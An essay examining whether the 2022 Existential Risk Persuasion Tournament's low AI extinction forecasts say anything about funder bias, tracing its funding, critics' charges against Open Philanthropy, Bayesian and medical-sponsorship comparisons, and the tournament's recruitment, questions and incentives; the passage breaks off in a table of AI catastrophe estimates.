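# Low AI extinction estimates in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as evidence on funder bias

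## The tournament and who paid for it

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons, pandemics, artificial intelligence and other dangers would kill a large part of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also tried to change one another's minds. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. The other 89 were experts, most of whom the organisers had recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk.

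The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 260. The median AI expert gave 3%, or about 1 in 33. "Extinction" meant the near-total end of humanity. The tournament had a separate category, "catastrophe", for the death of at least 10% of people within five years.

The word "superforecaster" comes from the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. He is known for the Good Judgment Project, a multi-year study of whether people can make better probability judgments about world events, and for *Superforecasting*, a book about its findings. Some volunteers in that research were consistently more accurate than the rest. Their record covers questions that resolve within about two years, so an estimate for 2100 is far outside it. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI),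 a research organisation that Tetlock co-founded, published the tournament's results in July 2023. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says the tournament brought these forecasters together with specialists because both groups had "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future".

People now cite the 0.38% in arguments about funder bias. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, is among the largest funders of work on the dangers of AI. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics say that such philanthropists pay for alarm about AI. A common reply is that Open Philanthropy funded the tournament, and the researchers published its low estimates even though the funder's own staff had stated much higher risks.

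The trouble with this reply is that Open Philanthropy did not pay for the tournament.

### The funders the researchers thank

The working paper *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) thanks the Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund in its acknowledgements, and does not list Open Philanthropy as a funder of the tournament. In spring 2022, before the forecasting began, the organisers published a call for participants with endorsements from a few people whom potential recruits might respect. One of them, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, wrote that his organisation had not funded the tournament, but that it looked like an exciting project based on an internal summary. He added, "I also expect to fund later x-risk-related forecasting work".

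Muehlhauser was well placed to know, and disclosing the funding would have had no downside in a message meant to attract experts. His statement and the acknowledgements settle the narrow question of who paid. But in the second half of the statement, he also told the organisers, before anyone had made a forecast, that a much richer funder was watching and expected to spend money in the area.

The order of events matters because money that arrives after an estimate is made cannot have influenced it, though the hope of money can influence an estimate long before any arrives.

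| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Open Philanthropy supports Tetlock's forecasting research | $500,000 |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy supports a Tetlock project on collaborative reasoning | $1,550,000 |
| July 2021 grant round | The Long-Term Future Fund pays part of the tournament's cost | $200,000 |
| Same project | An unnamed donor covers the remainder of the budget | $372,000 |
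| October 2021 | Open Philanthropy pays Tetlock's team to plan a possible large tournament | $275,000 |
| Spring 2022 | The organisers recruit participants; Muehlhauser makes the statement above | none |
| June to 31 October 2022 | Participants make and revise their forecasts | none |
| December 2022 | Open Philanthropy awards two grants to FRI | $6,305,675 over three years |
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy updates the amount of those grants | included above |
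| 10 July 2023 | FRI releases the report | none |

The mistake is understandable. Open Philanthropy paid the same professor before the tournament and the same team after it, and a prize and further grants followed after the report came out. Someone who looks up FRI's funding today will see Open Philanthropy's name repeatedly.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's grant

The Long-Term Future Fund was a pool of donations within the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It made small, early grants to people and projects that might improve humanity's long-run prospects, many of them concerned with AI. When EA Funds, which ran it, announced that the fund was closing, it said the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total.

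The tournament grant was large by those standards. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) first put the award at $572,000 in *July 2021*, the fund's report on that round of grants, then cut the fund's share to $200,000 because "another donor" had covered $372,000. Even $200,000 was about a fifth of what the fund gave out in the round. The recipients were Tetlock, the decision psychologist Pavel Atanasov, and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a superforecaster.

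Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, said the main benefit of the grant would be existential risk forecasts that outsiders would find more credible than the best available at the time. Bergal expected the added credibility to come from the people running the tournament, particularly Tetlock. Bergal guessed that the best existing forecasts were the odds in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the following century at about 1 in 10. That number is not directly comparable with the tournament's 0.38%, because existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse or loss of control as well as extinction.

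This rationale is equally consistent with wanting a famous name to endorse an alarming number and with wanting to know the answer, since a credible forecast is more useful whichever way it comes out. The choice of people is some evidence against the first reading, because a funder who only wanted an alarming number could have found more reliable sources for one. Bergal described the three as having strong backgrounds in forecasting but as "less well-versed in existential risk", and Tetlock's reputation rests on tracking whose forecasts were right.

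However, because the team knew less about existential risk, Bergal asked Max Daniel to check in with them regularly and help them meet relevant people in the existential risk community. Daniel was then chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund under the same organisation. This arrangement meant that people close to a funder could affect who took part and what they read. Any such influence probably raised the estimates, since people who work on existential risk tend to think the risk is considerable. It would mainly have affected the experts, since the superforecasters qualified through their accuracy records rather than their place in that community.

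### The other donor, and Musk's views

Bergal and colleagues do not name the donor who covered the $372,000. The acknowledgements list only two funders, so the Musk Foundation is the obvious candidate, but this is an inference, and the foundation may have ended up giving a different amount.

One reason for doubt is that the project grew. The proposal the fund approved had 10 long-run questions and 20 short-run ones. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later look at the tournament's accuracy, reports 172. The organisers had also offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000 each, depending on engagement and accuracy. If all 169 got only the minimum, pay alone would have come to $338,000. An average of about $3,400 would have used up the whole $572,000, leaving nothing for staff, software or prizes. The tournament therefore quite likely cost more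 than the 2021 budget, and one or both funders may have given more money.

Elon Musk, like Open Philanthropy's staff, was on record as worried about AI. At a symposium at MIT in October 2014, he guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. The Musk Foundation's giving partly fits that concern. The encyclopaedia article *Musk Foundation* lists among its beneficiaries OpenAI, which Musk helped to found, and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from AI. It also lists the Sierra Club, Oxfam and the Wikimedia Foundation, so the foundation is not devoted to AI risk. The University of Pennsylvania, which employs Tetlock, is on the list too, but this is not evidence that the foundation paid for the tournament, because the university is large and Musk studied there.

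Without Open Philanthropy as a funder, the popular argument is weaker but still has some force. The two remaining funders were Musk's foundation and a fund that existed to protect the long-term future and gave much of its money to AI safety. Musk had called AI a leading threat to humanity in 2014. Neither funder had an obvious interest in a figure as low as 0.38%, so funders known for their concern still paid for a study whose results were less alarming than their own views. The contrast is less sharp than usually claimed because Musk's remark is weak evidence of why his foundation made one particular grant years later. Unlike some of Open Philanthropy's staff, he also gave no probability to compare with the result.

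### How much of the fund's money was Open Philanthropy's

One objection is that the Long-Term Future Fund was not really separate from Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy supplied the fund's money and an Open Philanthropy employee ran it, then the acknowledgements would name only the fund that made the grant, not the source of its money.

The claim about staff is correct. In an August 2023 statement about the two organisations, EA Funds said that Bergal joined the fund in June 2020, became its chair in February 2021 and started at Open Philanthropy in April 2021. The tournament's grant round closed about three months later. Bergal volunteered for the fund, and the grant report includes a notice that its views are personal and not those of Open Philanthropy. Still, Bergal wrote up the case for the tournament while employed by Open Philanthropy. Bergal's supervisor there, Claire Zabel,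 also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds.

The part about money is much weaker. EA Funds wrote in the same statement that most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money had come from sources other than Open Philanthropy. It also said that Open Philanthropy had contributed "a substantial proportion" of the budget, but this referred to the year before August 2023, long after the tournament grant. The big transfer also came too late to fund that grant. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* lists an award of $7,783,000 over two years, made in February 2022 and shared between the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund.

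The fund spent $1.4 million in 2020, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), and wanted to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. To help close the gap, it applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker. By the July round it had received $675,000 through that application from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on AI risk. His gift equalled more than two thirds of the total granted in the round that funded the tournament.

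EA Funds gave no exact share for Open Philanthropy, but it said most of the fund's money came from elsewhere, which sets a rough ceiling. If Open Philanthropy supplied just under half of the fund's money, it supplied just under $100,000 of the $200,000 grant, or about 17% of the $572,000 budget. This assumes that the proportion over the fund's whole history is a fair guide to its early years. The true figure for mid-2021 is likely lower, because the large grants came later. People who call the tournament Open Philanthropy-funded do not have in mind a contribution of that size, made through an intermediary that chose the project itself.

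A dominant funder can also influence the judgment of people around it without giving them instructions. EA Funds reported several conversations with fund managers who thought they should give more weight to Open Philanthropy's views than Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker considered necessary. When the two organisations decided to separate in 2023, they hoped this would, among other things, make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. These examples concern grantmakers, however, and the 0.38% estimate came from superforecasters, whose pay depended on their engagement and accuracy. Such deference could have affected whether the fund backed the tournament, but it is hard to see how it would have influenced the median superforecaster.

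### Before the tournament and after it

Open Philanthropy's direct dealings with Tetlock began earlier. It made its first forecasting grants in 2015 and has explained that its staff often attach predictions to the grants they approve, so it had a practical use for better methods. In March 2016 it granted $500,000, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting*. In July 2017 it granted $1,550,000 for "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster", a system meant to reward people for reasoning well together in a debate or a forecasting exercise, which is similar to what the tournament later tried to do. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock's "Making Conversations Smarter, Faster" Forecasting Project* (2017) lists Muehlhauser as the staff member who investigated that grant.

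The $275,000 grant from October 2021 is the one real ambiguity in the claim that Open Philanthropy did not fund the tournament. According to Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning*, the grant was to let Tetlock's team "develop a detailed plan for a possible large-scale forecasting tournament". The aim was to learn how to get accurate forecasts about distant and sometimes hard-to-define events. That sounds very much like the XPT, which began eight months later.

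The $275,000 planning grant was more likely for a bigger successor to the XPT. By October 2021 the XPT already had a proposal, a budget and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, so "possible" would be an odd word for it. The following spring, Muehlhauser also distinguished this tournament from later work that Open Philanthropy expected to fund and that would learn from it. Open Philanthropy then described its later grants to FRI as following on from the planning money. But the same team was preparing the XPT in those months, and planning one tournament helps with running another. The safest wording is that Open Philanthropy paid none of the tournament's own costs but did pay the team for closely related planning.

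The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) became publicly known only after participants had made their last forecast updates on 31 October 2022. An index to the blog Astral Codex Ten lists the first notice of FRI's founding on 19 December. In its launch announcement, FRI called the tournament "our group's recently completed project" and promised to analyse and report on it alongside new research. The core team had six members, including Tetlock and Karger.

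The Open Philanthropy money arrived in the same month. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists two grants, dated December 2022 and totalling $6,305,675 over three years. Their stated purpose was to fund a new forecasting platform and experiments on forecasting techniques, not the tournament report. That distinction matters little in an organisation of six people, where the report's writers and the platform's builders are on the same payroll. The grants come to about $2.1 million a year, and together they are eleven times the tournament's 2021 budget. Open Philanthropy was probably FRI's main source of income while the report was being finished, but neither funder gave the institute's total income, so the degree of dependence is unclear.

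Open Philanthropy changed the award in June 2023, a month before the report came out. It published the revised sum without the earlier figure, so the December award may have been smaller or larger. If it was smaller, Open Philanthropy increased FRI's funding seven months after the forecasts closed, when the report was nearly ready.

FRI's dependence on Open Philanthropy therefore changed over the course of the project. In 2021, when the team designed the tournament, Open Philanthropy had funded Tetlock before and would soon do so again, and one of its employees chaired the fund that paid part of the cost. From June to October 2022, while the participants were forecasting, their pay came from other sources. The organisers knew that Open Philanthropy might support their next project, which gave them a reason to do work that it would respect. This gave the superforecasters hardly any reason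 to change their estimates, and if the organisers had wanted to please Open Philanthropy with an alarming answer, 0.38% was a poor result. From December 2022 the dependence was direct and large, but the estimates were already fixed. The organisers still had to decide which figures to put first, how to explain the gap between 0.38% and 3%, how much to say about the weaknesses of either group, and when to release the report.

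## The charge that funders pay for alarm, and what it predicts

People who allege funder bias mean different things by it, and whether a figure of 0.38% counts against the charge depends on which they mean. Some claim that philanthropists get the conclusions they pay for, while others claim only that the money goes to people who were already worried. Critics had published both claims by the end of 2023, the year FRI released the tournament's results, and American officials have since turned them into a political slogan.

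### The critics

On 13 October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation into Open Philanthropy's spending on AI policy. The year before, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given a technology policy centre at Georgetown University $97 million in two grants.

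Most of the critics in the article objected to what this money made people talk about. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that AI already causes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the concern with extinction "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely such an outcome was. FRI had published the tournament's estimates of that likelihood three months earlier.

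The article also described a possible financial motive. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Raji argued that a licensing system for advanced AI, which some of the grantees supported, would protect those companies from smaller competitors. Moskovitz replied that any profit from the investment would go back into philanthropy. Four days later, Fortune (2023) made the charge in harsher terms, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

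Within weeks an anonymous blogger, 1a3orn, applied the charge to research. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn checked the evidence behind a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which warned against releasing highly capable AI models for anyone to download. Many of its citations on biological weapons led back to one experiment, in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. No comparison group tried the same task with an ordinary search engine, so the experiment could not have shown that chatbots gave no extra help. Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations involved, and 1a3orn accused it of paying for research that was "always going to give the same result".

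1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have been sincerely curious and funded careless experiments, or it might have got the citations it wanted for a policy it already favoured. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that a number of AI researchers had shared the post. Researchers behind a follow-up experiment conceded that, without a search-engine control, their paper did not show that the open models of the time significantly raised the risk from non-experts, but they stood by their claim about future models. Other readers pointed out that the policy paper did not call existing models too risky, so 1a3orn's description of it as a case for a ban was too strong.

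1a3orn's main criterion, that a study can support a conclusion only if its results could have contradicted that conclusion, is also a good one for the tournament. The tournament meets it more easily than the chatbot experiment does, because participants could give any probability from 0 to 100%.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, was more interested in the total amount of money. In *2023*, a December review in Techdirt of what Weiss-Blatt called the year of AI panic, the researcher mainly claimed that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars since 2014 on groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt named Open Philanthropy as the largest source and also listed the Long-Term Future Fund, so the tournament's two funders are also under suspicion on this account. The same article reports that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the funding for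 the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In another Techdirt article, *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt dates the movement's turn towards AI to 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up this work in autumn 2025. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, separately alleged that some safety advocates were secretly serving themselves or billionaires. The groups concerned called this intimidation. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November Sacks blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money". Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt,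 whose total had by then passed $1 billion.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had influenced public opinion. In it, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. This is very weak evidence, since China and the United States differ in many ways besides philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If propaganda had caused the distrust, we would expect people to mention those dangers.

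Sacks has since left the White House and started a political fundraising group for AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April. By September 2026 the Defense Department was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. Not all the critics oppose regulation. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the present harms of automated systems, points in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) to $336 million from Open Philanthropy as a sign that talk of superintelligence affects where resources go.

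Two other versions of the charge concern journalists and evaluators. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* objects that Open Philanthropy and like-minded donors fund a fellowship that pays reporters' salaries at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian. Bass (2026) alleged a feedback loop in a post on X. Bass estimated that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, and argued that Anthropic's growth therefore provides more money both for alarm about AI and for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models.

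Bass's theory would be hard to test with any published number, because a frightening report from METR would count as alarm and a reassuring one as protection for Anthropic's share price. The theory also explains little about 2022, years before the boom in that stock.

### The funder's reply

Open Philanthropy has mostly answered that it does not require grantees to agree with it. Its spokesperson Mike Levine told Politico that many of its grantees in AI policy did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe, and called the suggestion of a financial motive misguided. RAND and the Georgetown centre said that funders had no control over their findings.

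Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, gave a fuller account around the end of 2024. He wrote that his team spent almost no time advocating particular policies. Because it was unsure how large the risk was and which dangers were most worrying, it had spent most of its money on developing talent and on basic research. Its grantees often disagreed with one another and sometimes pushed for nearly opposite policies. Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected some basic premise of its work on global catastrophes, including people who doubted that AI could cause one. He added that AI was a minority of Open Philanthropy's spending and that global health and development had received far more.

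In the discussion that followed, one critic doubted that this tolerance extended to attacks on Moskovitz or Good Ventures, the main source of the money, and guessed that an organisation that publicly attacked either would be less likely to get a grant.

Muehlhauser's account is a reasonable answer to the claim that Open Philanthropy dictates conclusions, but it does much less to address the claim that Open Philanthropy chooses who gets to reach them. A funder that spends most of its money on developing talent greatly influences who works in a field, whatever those people later write. The Horizon fellowship is an example. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not screen candidates for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But in an August 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy described eligible candidates as sharing its interest in global catastrophes, and also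 said that the programme valued ideological diversity. Both statements can be sincere, and the fellows would still probably be more worried than a random sample of technology specialists.

Alexander Berger, who has led the organisation since before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, at first disagreed with his colleagues about its AI work. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that he had doubted whether the work was as important or tractable as they thought, but changed his mind as AI progress kept beating his expectations. In 2025 the organisation more than tripled its spending on technical AI safety, from $46 million to $157 million. The progress Berger cites was real, although a critic could say that he adopted the organisation's prevailing view.

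Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but he expects much of the next wave of philanthropy to come from people with shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on how much those companies are worth. That is a serious worry for 2027, but a funder whose money comes from AI shares would have reasons to want reassurance as well as alarm.

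Adelstein also made a more general reply to Roytburg, that some wealthy people's belief that a risk is serious is no argument against it. This is correct about arguments, which a reader can check without knowing who paid for them, but it is less helpful with forecasts. A probability of extinction by 2100 rests almost entirely on the forecaster's judgment, and readers who cannot check that judgment have to ask how the forecaster came to be on the panel and what the forecaster had to gain.

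### Two forms of the charge, and five places to look

The strong form of the charge is that researchers slant their findings to please the funder, or that the funder blocks reports it dislikes and drops the people who wrote them. 1a3orn's less charitable explanation and Sacks's talk of propaganda money are both versions of this charge.

The weak form of the charge is that funders select people and questions. They support people who already think AI might be catastrophic, and those people honestly report what they believe. Raji's complaint about the attention of Congress is an example of this form. A field could become far too worried in this way without anyone writing anything they thought was false, which makes the weak form more plausible and harder to detect.

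A funder of either kind can influence a study, and what happens to it afterward, at five points. The two forms of the charge predict different things at each.

| Point of influence | If money buys conclusions | If money selects people and questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of project | The funder picks studies whose answer it can predict | The funder picks studies of catastrophe over studies of everyday harms, without knowing the answer |
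| Design and recruitment | The wording, the incentives or the panel make a low estimate unlikely | The panel leans towards people from worried circles, who answer freely |
| Publication | Low estimates come out late, in obscure places or not at all | Low estimates come out, perhaps with more effort spent on explaining them than on explaining high ones |
| Reward | Researchers who report low estimates lose later funding | Researchers who work on the funder's questions keep their funding whatever they find |
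| Use | The funder quotes high estimates and ignores low ones | The funder knows the low estimates but trusts the people behind the high ones |

The strong and weak forms of the charge are easiest to tell apart by what they predict about publication and reward. If money buys conclusions, as the strong form holds, the 0.38% estimate should have been hard to publish and bad for the careers of the people who published it. The weak form, that money selects people, predicts neither. The publication of such a low estimate is therefore evidence against the strong form but very little evidence about the weak one.

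The tournament's recruitment counts somewhat against the weak form of the charge, because a funder that backs only people who are already worried has no reason to pay for a large panel of generalist forecasters. That would be true even if the generalists had put the risk at 5%. The experts' estimates fit the weak form better. If an interest in catastrophe draws people into the study of AI risk, and grants keep them there, experts should give higher estimates than outsiders, as they did. But the same gap would appear if the experts simply understood the subject better, so it can't show on its own that selection distorted anything.

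### How far one low estimate should move the odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form it reads:

odds of bias after the evidence = odds of bias before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the funder is biased, divided by its probability if the funder is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of bias unchanged, and a ratio well below 1 makes bias much less likely.

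These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a study finds a low risk. It would be published 30% of the time under a biased funder and 90% of the time under an unbiased one, since some studies go unpublished for reasons unrelated to bias. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.90, or one third. After seeing the study published, someone who had thought bias and no bias equally likely should move to odds of 1 to 3, a 25% probability of bias.

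If the funder did not pay for the study and has little control over it, the 30% might rise to 80%, still short of 90% because some researchers may hope for a grant later. The ratio becomes 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89, and the probability of bias falls only from 50% to about 47%. An equally low result is then hardly evidence about the funder. This considerably weakens the popular argument, because Open Philanthropy did not pay for the tournament. The real case is probably somewhere between the two examples, because Open Philanthropy was paying FRI by the time the report came out.

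The 30% may be too low even for a funder that did pay for alarm. Participants had spent months on the tournament and knew what they had forecast, so they would have asked questions if the report had never appeared or had left out the superforecasters. A biased team could more easily have published everything and put the 3% first.

A low probability is also less embarrassing for these funders than their critics tend to assume. Berger told Smith that the original case for working on AI was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". A 0.38% chance of killing about 8 billion people is roughly 30 million expected deaths. A funder who reasons this way would prefer a higher number, but this one is more than enough to justify a grant programme.

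However, the 30% and 90% describe only what happens once a low result exists, and a biased funder who paid for the study might have prevented one. If biased design and recruitment made a low result half as likely, the likelihood ratio would halve to one sixth, and the probability of bias would fall to about 14%. This applies to the Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund only to the extent that they could influence the design, and it hardly applies to Open Philanthropy.

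Selection is a bigger problem, and people who cite the tournament rarely mention it. They chose it because its result was surprising, not at random from all the research that worried philanthropists have supported. Suppose a biased funder had paid for ten studies with low results and independently allowed each to be published 30% of the time. The chance that at least one would appear is 97%. A defender looking for a counterexample would almost certainly find one, so finding it should barely change anyone's mind. The tournament is a better example than most because it was large and had a well-known leader, but defenders still selected it for its result.

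### How medicine measures funder bias

Medical researchers have a better way to test for funder bias, because they have thousands of studies to compare. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

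The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on two of the usual quality checks, how well they randomised patients and how well they followed them up, and the sponsored studies were more often properly blinded. But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies. Much of the bias in sponsors' favour probably comes from choices that these checks don't cover, such as testing a new drug against a weak competitor or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished, neither of which requires faking data.

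The size of the effect helps in judging the tournament as evidence about funder bias. If half of independent studies favoured a treatment, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. The other 36% would be unfavourable, even though the bias is well documented. Someone who began with even odds on bias of that size and then saw one unfavourable sponsored study should lower the probability only to about 42%, so one such study is weak evidence against bias.

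The same test of AI risk forecasting would need dozens of similar studies of the same outcome over the same period, some with worried funders and some without. The Cochrane ratios compare two frequencies, and one tournament provides neither. Nobody ran a second XPT with the same questions and funding from a donor who dismissed the danger. For a single study, the best available evidence is the record of who made each decision and what they stood to gain or lose.

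## How the tournament produced its estimates

Between spring and autumn 2022, the tournament's organisers decided whom to admit, what to ask, how participants would debate and what they could earn money for. Each choice could have raised or lowered the estimates, whether or not a funder encouraged it.

### Who took part

Superforecasters were the easier group to recruit. Karger, who is also FRI's research director, said in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the organisers wrote to many of them personally and posted on the forum where they coordinate their projects (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Superforecasters qualified on their accuracy records, so the organisers had little room to pick people with convenient opinions.

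Nobody has a comparable record on human extinction, so choosing the experts took more judgment. The organisers approached groups that work on existential risk, university departments and company research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. According to the tournament's report, two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The final group included 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 "general" experts who study long-run risks to humanity.

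Those numbers add up to the 80 experts given in the report, which leaves 89 superforecasters among the 169 participants. Hadshar's post on the AI results, written jointly with FRI, reverses the two figures, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The post's own table supports the report's figures, because it lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, more than the 80 the post gives for the whole group.

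Only the AI specialists counted as domain experts on AI, and 29 of them answered the question about extinction by 2100. The 3% quoted as the expert view is the median of their answers. Karger called the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who happened to be willing to take part, and did not claim they represent AI researchers in general.

The organisers' stated criteria for selecting experts were publications and work history. The application form also asked for views on existential risk, so they could have selected by opinion, but there is no sign that they favoured worried or unworried applicants.

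### What the organisers asked

The organisers spent about six months writing definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered outcomes from mild harm to human extinction. Under their definition, AI would cause extinction if it reduced the world's population below 5,000.

The extinction question would resolve as "no" even if AI systems permanently took control of the world and left 10,000 people alive. This demanding threshold probably led both groups to give lower estimates than they would have given for existential catastrophe, which the organisers did not ask about.

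In one documented case, the funders' concerns changed the tournament's design. They worried about information hazards, the danger that spreading true information will help someone do harm, so the organisers left questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament and asked them only in a survey afterwards. Hadshar and FRI disclose this in the footnotes to their post. The change has no obvious bearing on the AI estimates, and caution about pathogens doesn't imply a preference for high or low numbers, but the funders did have some influence over the questions.

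### Four stages of argument

In the first stage, each participant forecast independently. The organisers then grouped the superforecasters into teams, put the experts in separate teams that each included all the fields, and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, they merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could update once more. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, and by the end they had produced more than five million words.

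Every participant answered the main questions about existential risks and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as AI spending and the state of democracy. Matt Clancy, who used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), counts 59 questions in all and says the typical participant spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Many questions covered several dates, which probably explains why FRI later counted 172.

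Few AI specialists took part in these discussions. The team summaries quoted by Hadshar and FRI come from nine merged teams. If those were all the teams, each began with three or four AI experts and may have had only about two by the end, because half of all the experts dropped out. Superforecasters who wanted to argue about AI would mostly have argued with each other or with specialists in other fields.

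### What the payments rewarded

For short-run questions the organisers held money in escrow, to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to the most accurate forecasters. They used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is a common example. It gives a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is q expects a penalty of

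q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. Exaggerating in either direction therefore costs money on average.

This can't work for extinction by 2100. Hardly any participants would live to collect the bonus, and if the event happened there would be nobody to pay it. Even humanity's survival to 2100 would show very little about which group was right. A forecast of 3% would get a Brier penalty of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% would get 0.000014, which is almost the same. Survival is also only about 1.03 times as likely if the superforecasters are right as if the experts are right (0.9962 / 0.97), so someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should move from 50% to 50.7% in favour of the superforecasters.

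Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, before the tournament began, that forecasting tournaments depend on feedback about accuracy, which comes slowly for existential risk and has few good short-run proxies. They therefore relied on reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions, in which people earn money for predicting other people's forecasts. Each participant gave a personal estimate, then predicted the superforecasters' estimate and the experts' estimate. Participants scored better the closer their predictions were.

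There is some evidence that this works. Karger and collaborators randomly divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and asked them questions that would resolve quickly. One group had no incentive, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one. But nobody knows whether the result holds for events 78 years away.

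Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament report mainly presents participants' own beliefs, which earned them nothing directly. The organisers paid for predictions of other people's forecasts, not for the 0.38% or the 3%. People who cite the tournament often get this wrong, and Hadshar and FRI describe the long-run forecasts as incentivised. The lack of direct payment is reassuring about funder bias, since participants could not make money by giving a number that a funder would like, but they also lost no money by giving a careless one.

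The organisers also gave cash prizes for persuasion to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Such a vote may favour arguments that the team already likes, which would have helped each group keep its original view in the second stage, when the groups were still separate.

### The estimates

Hadshar and FRI report these medians for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
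|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
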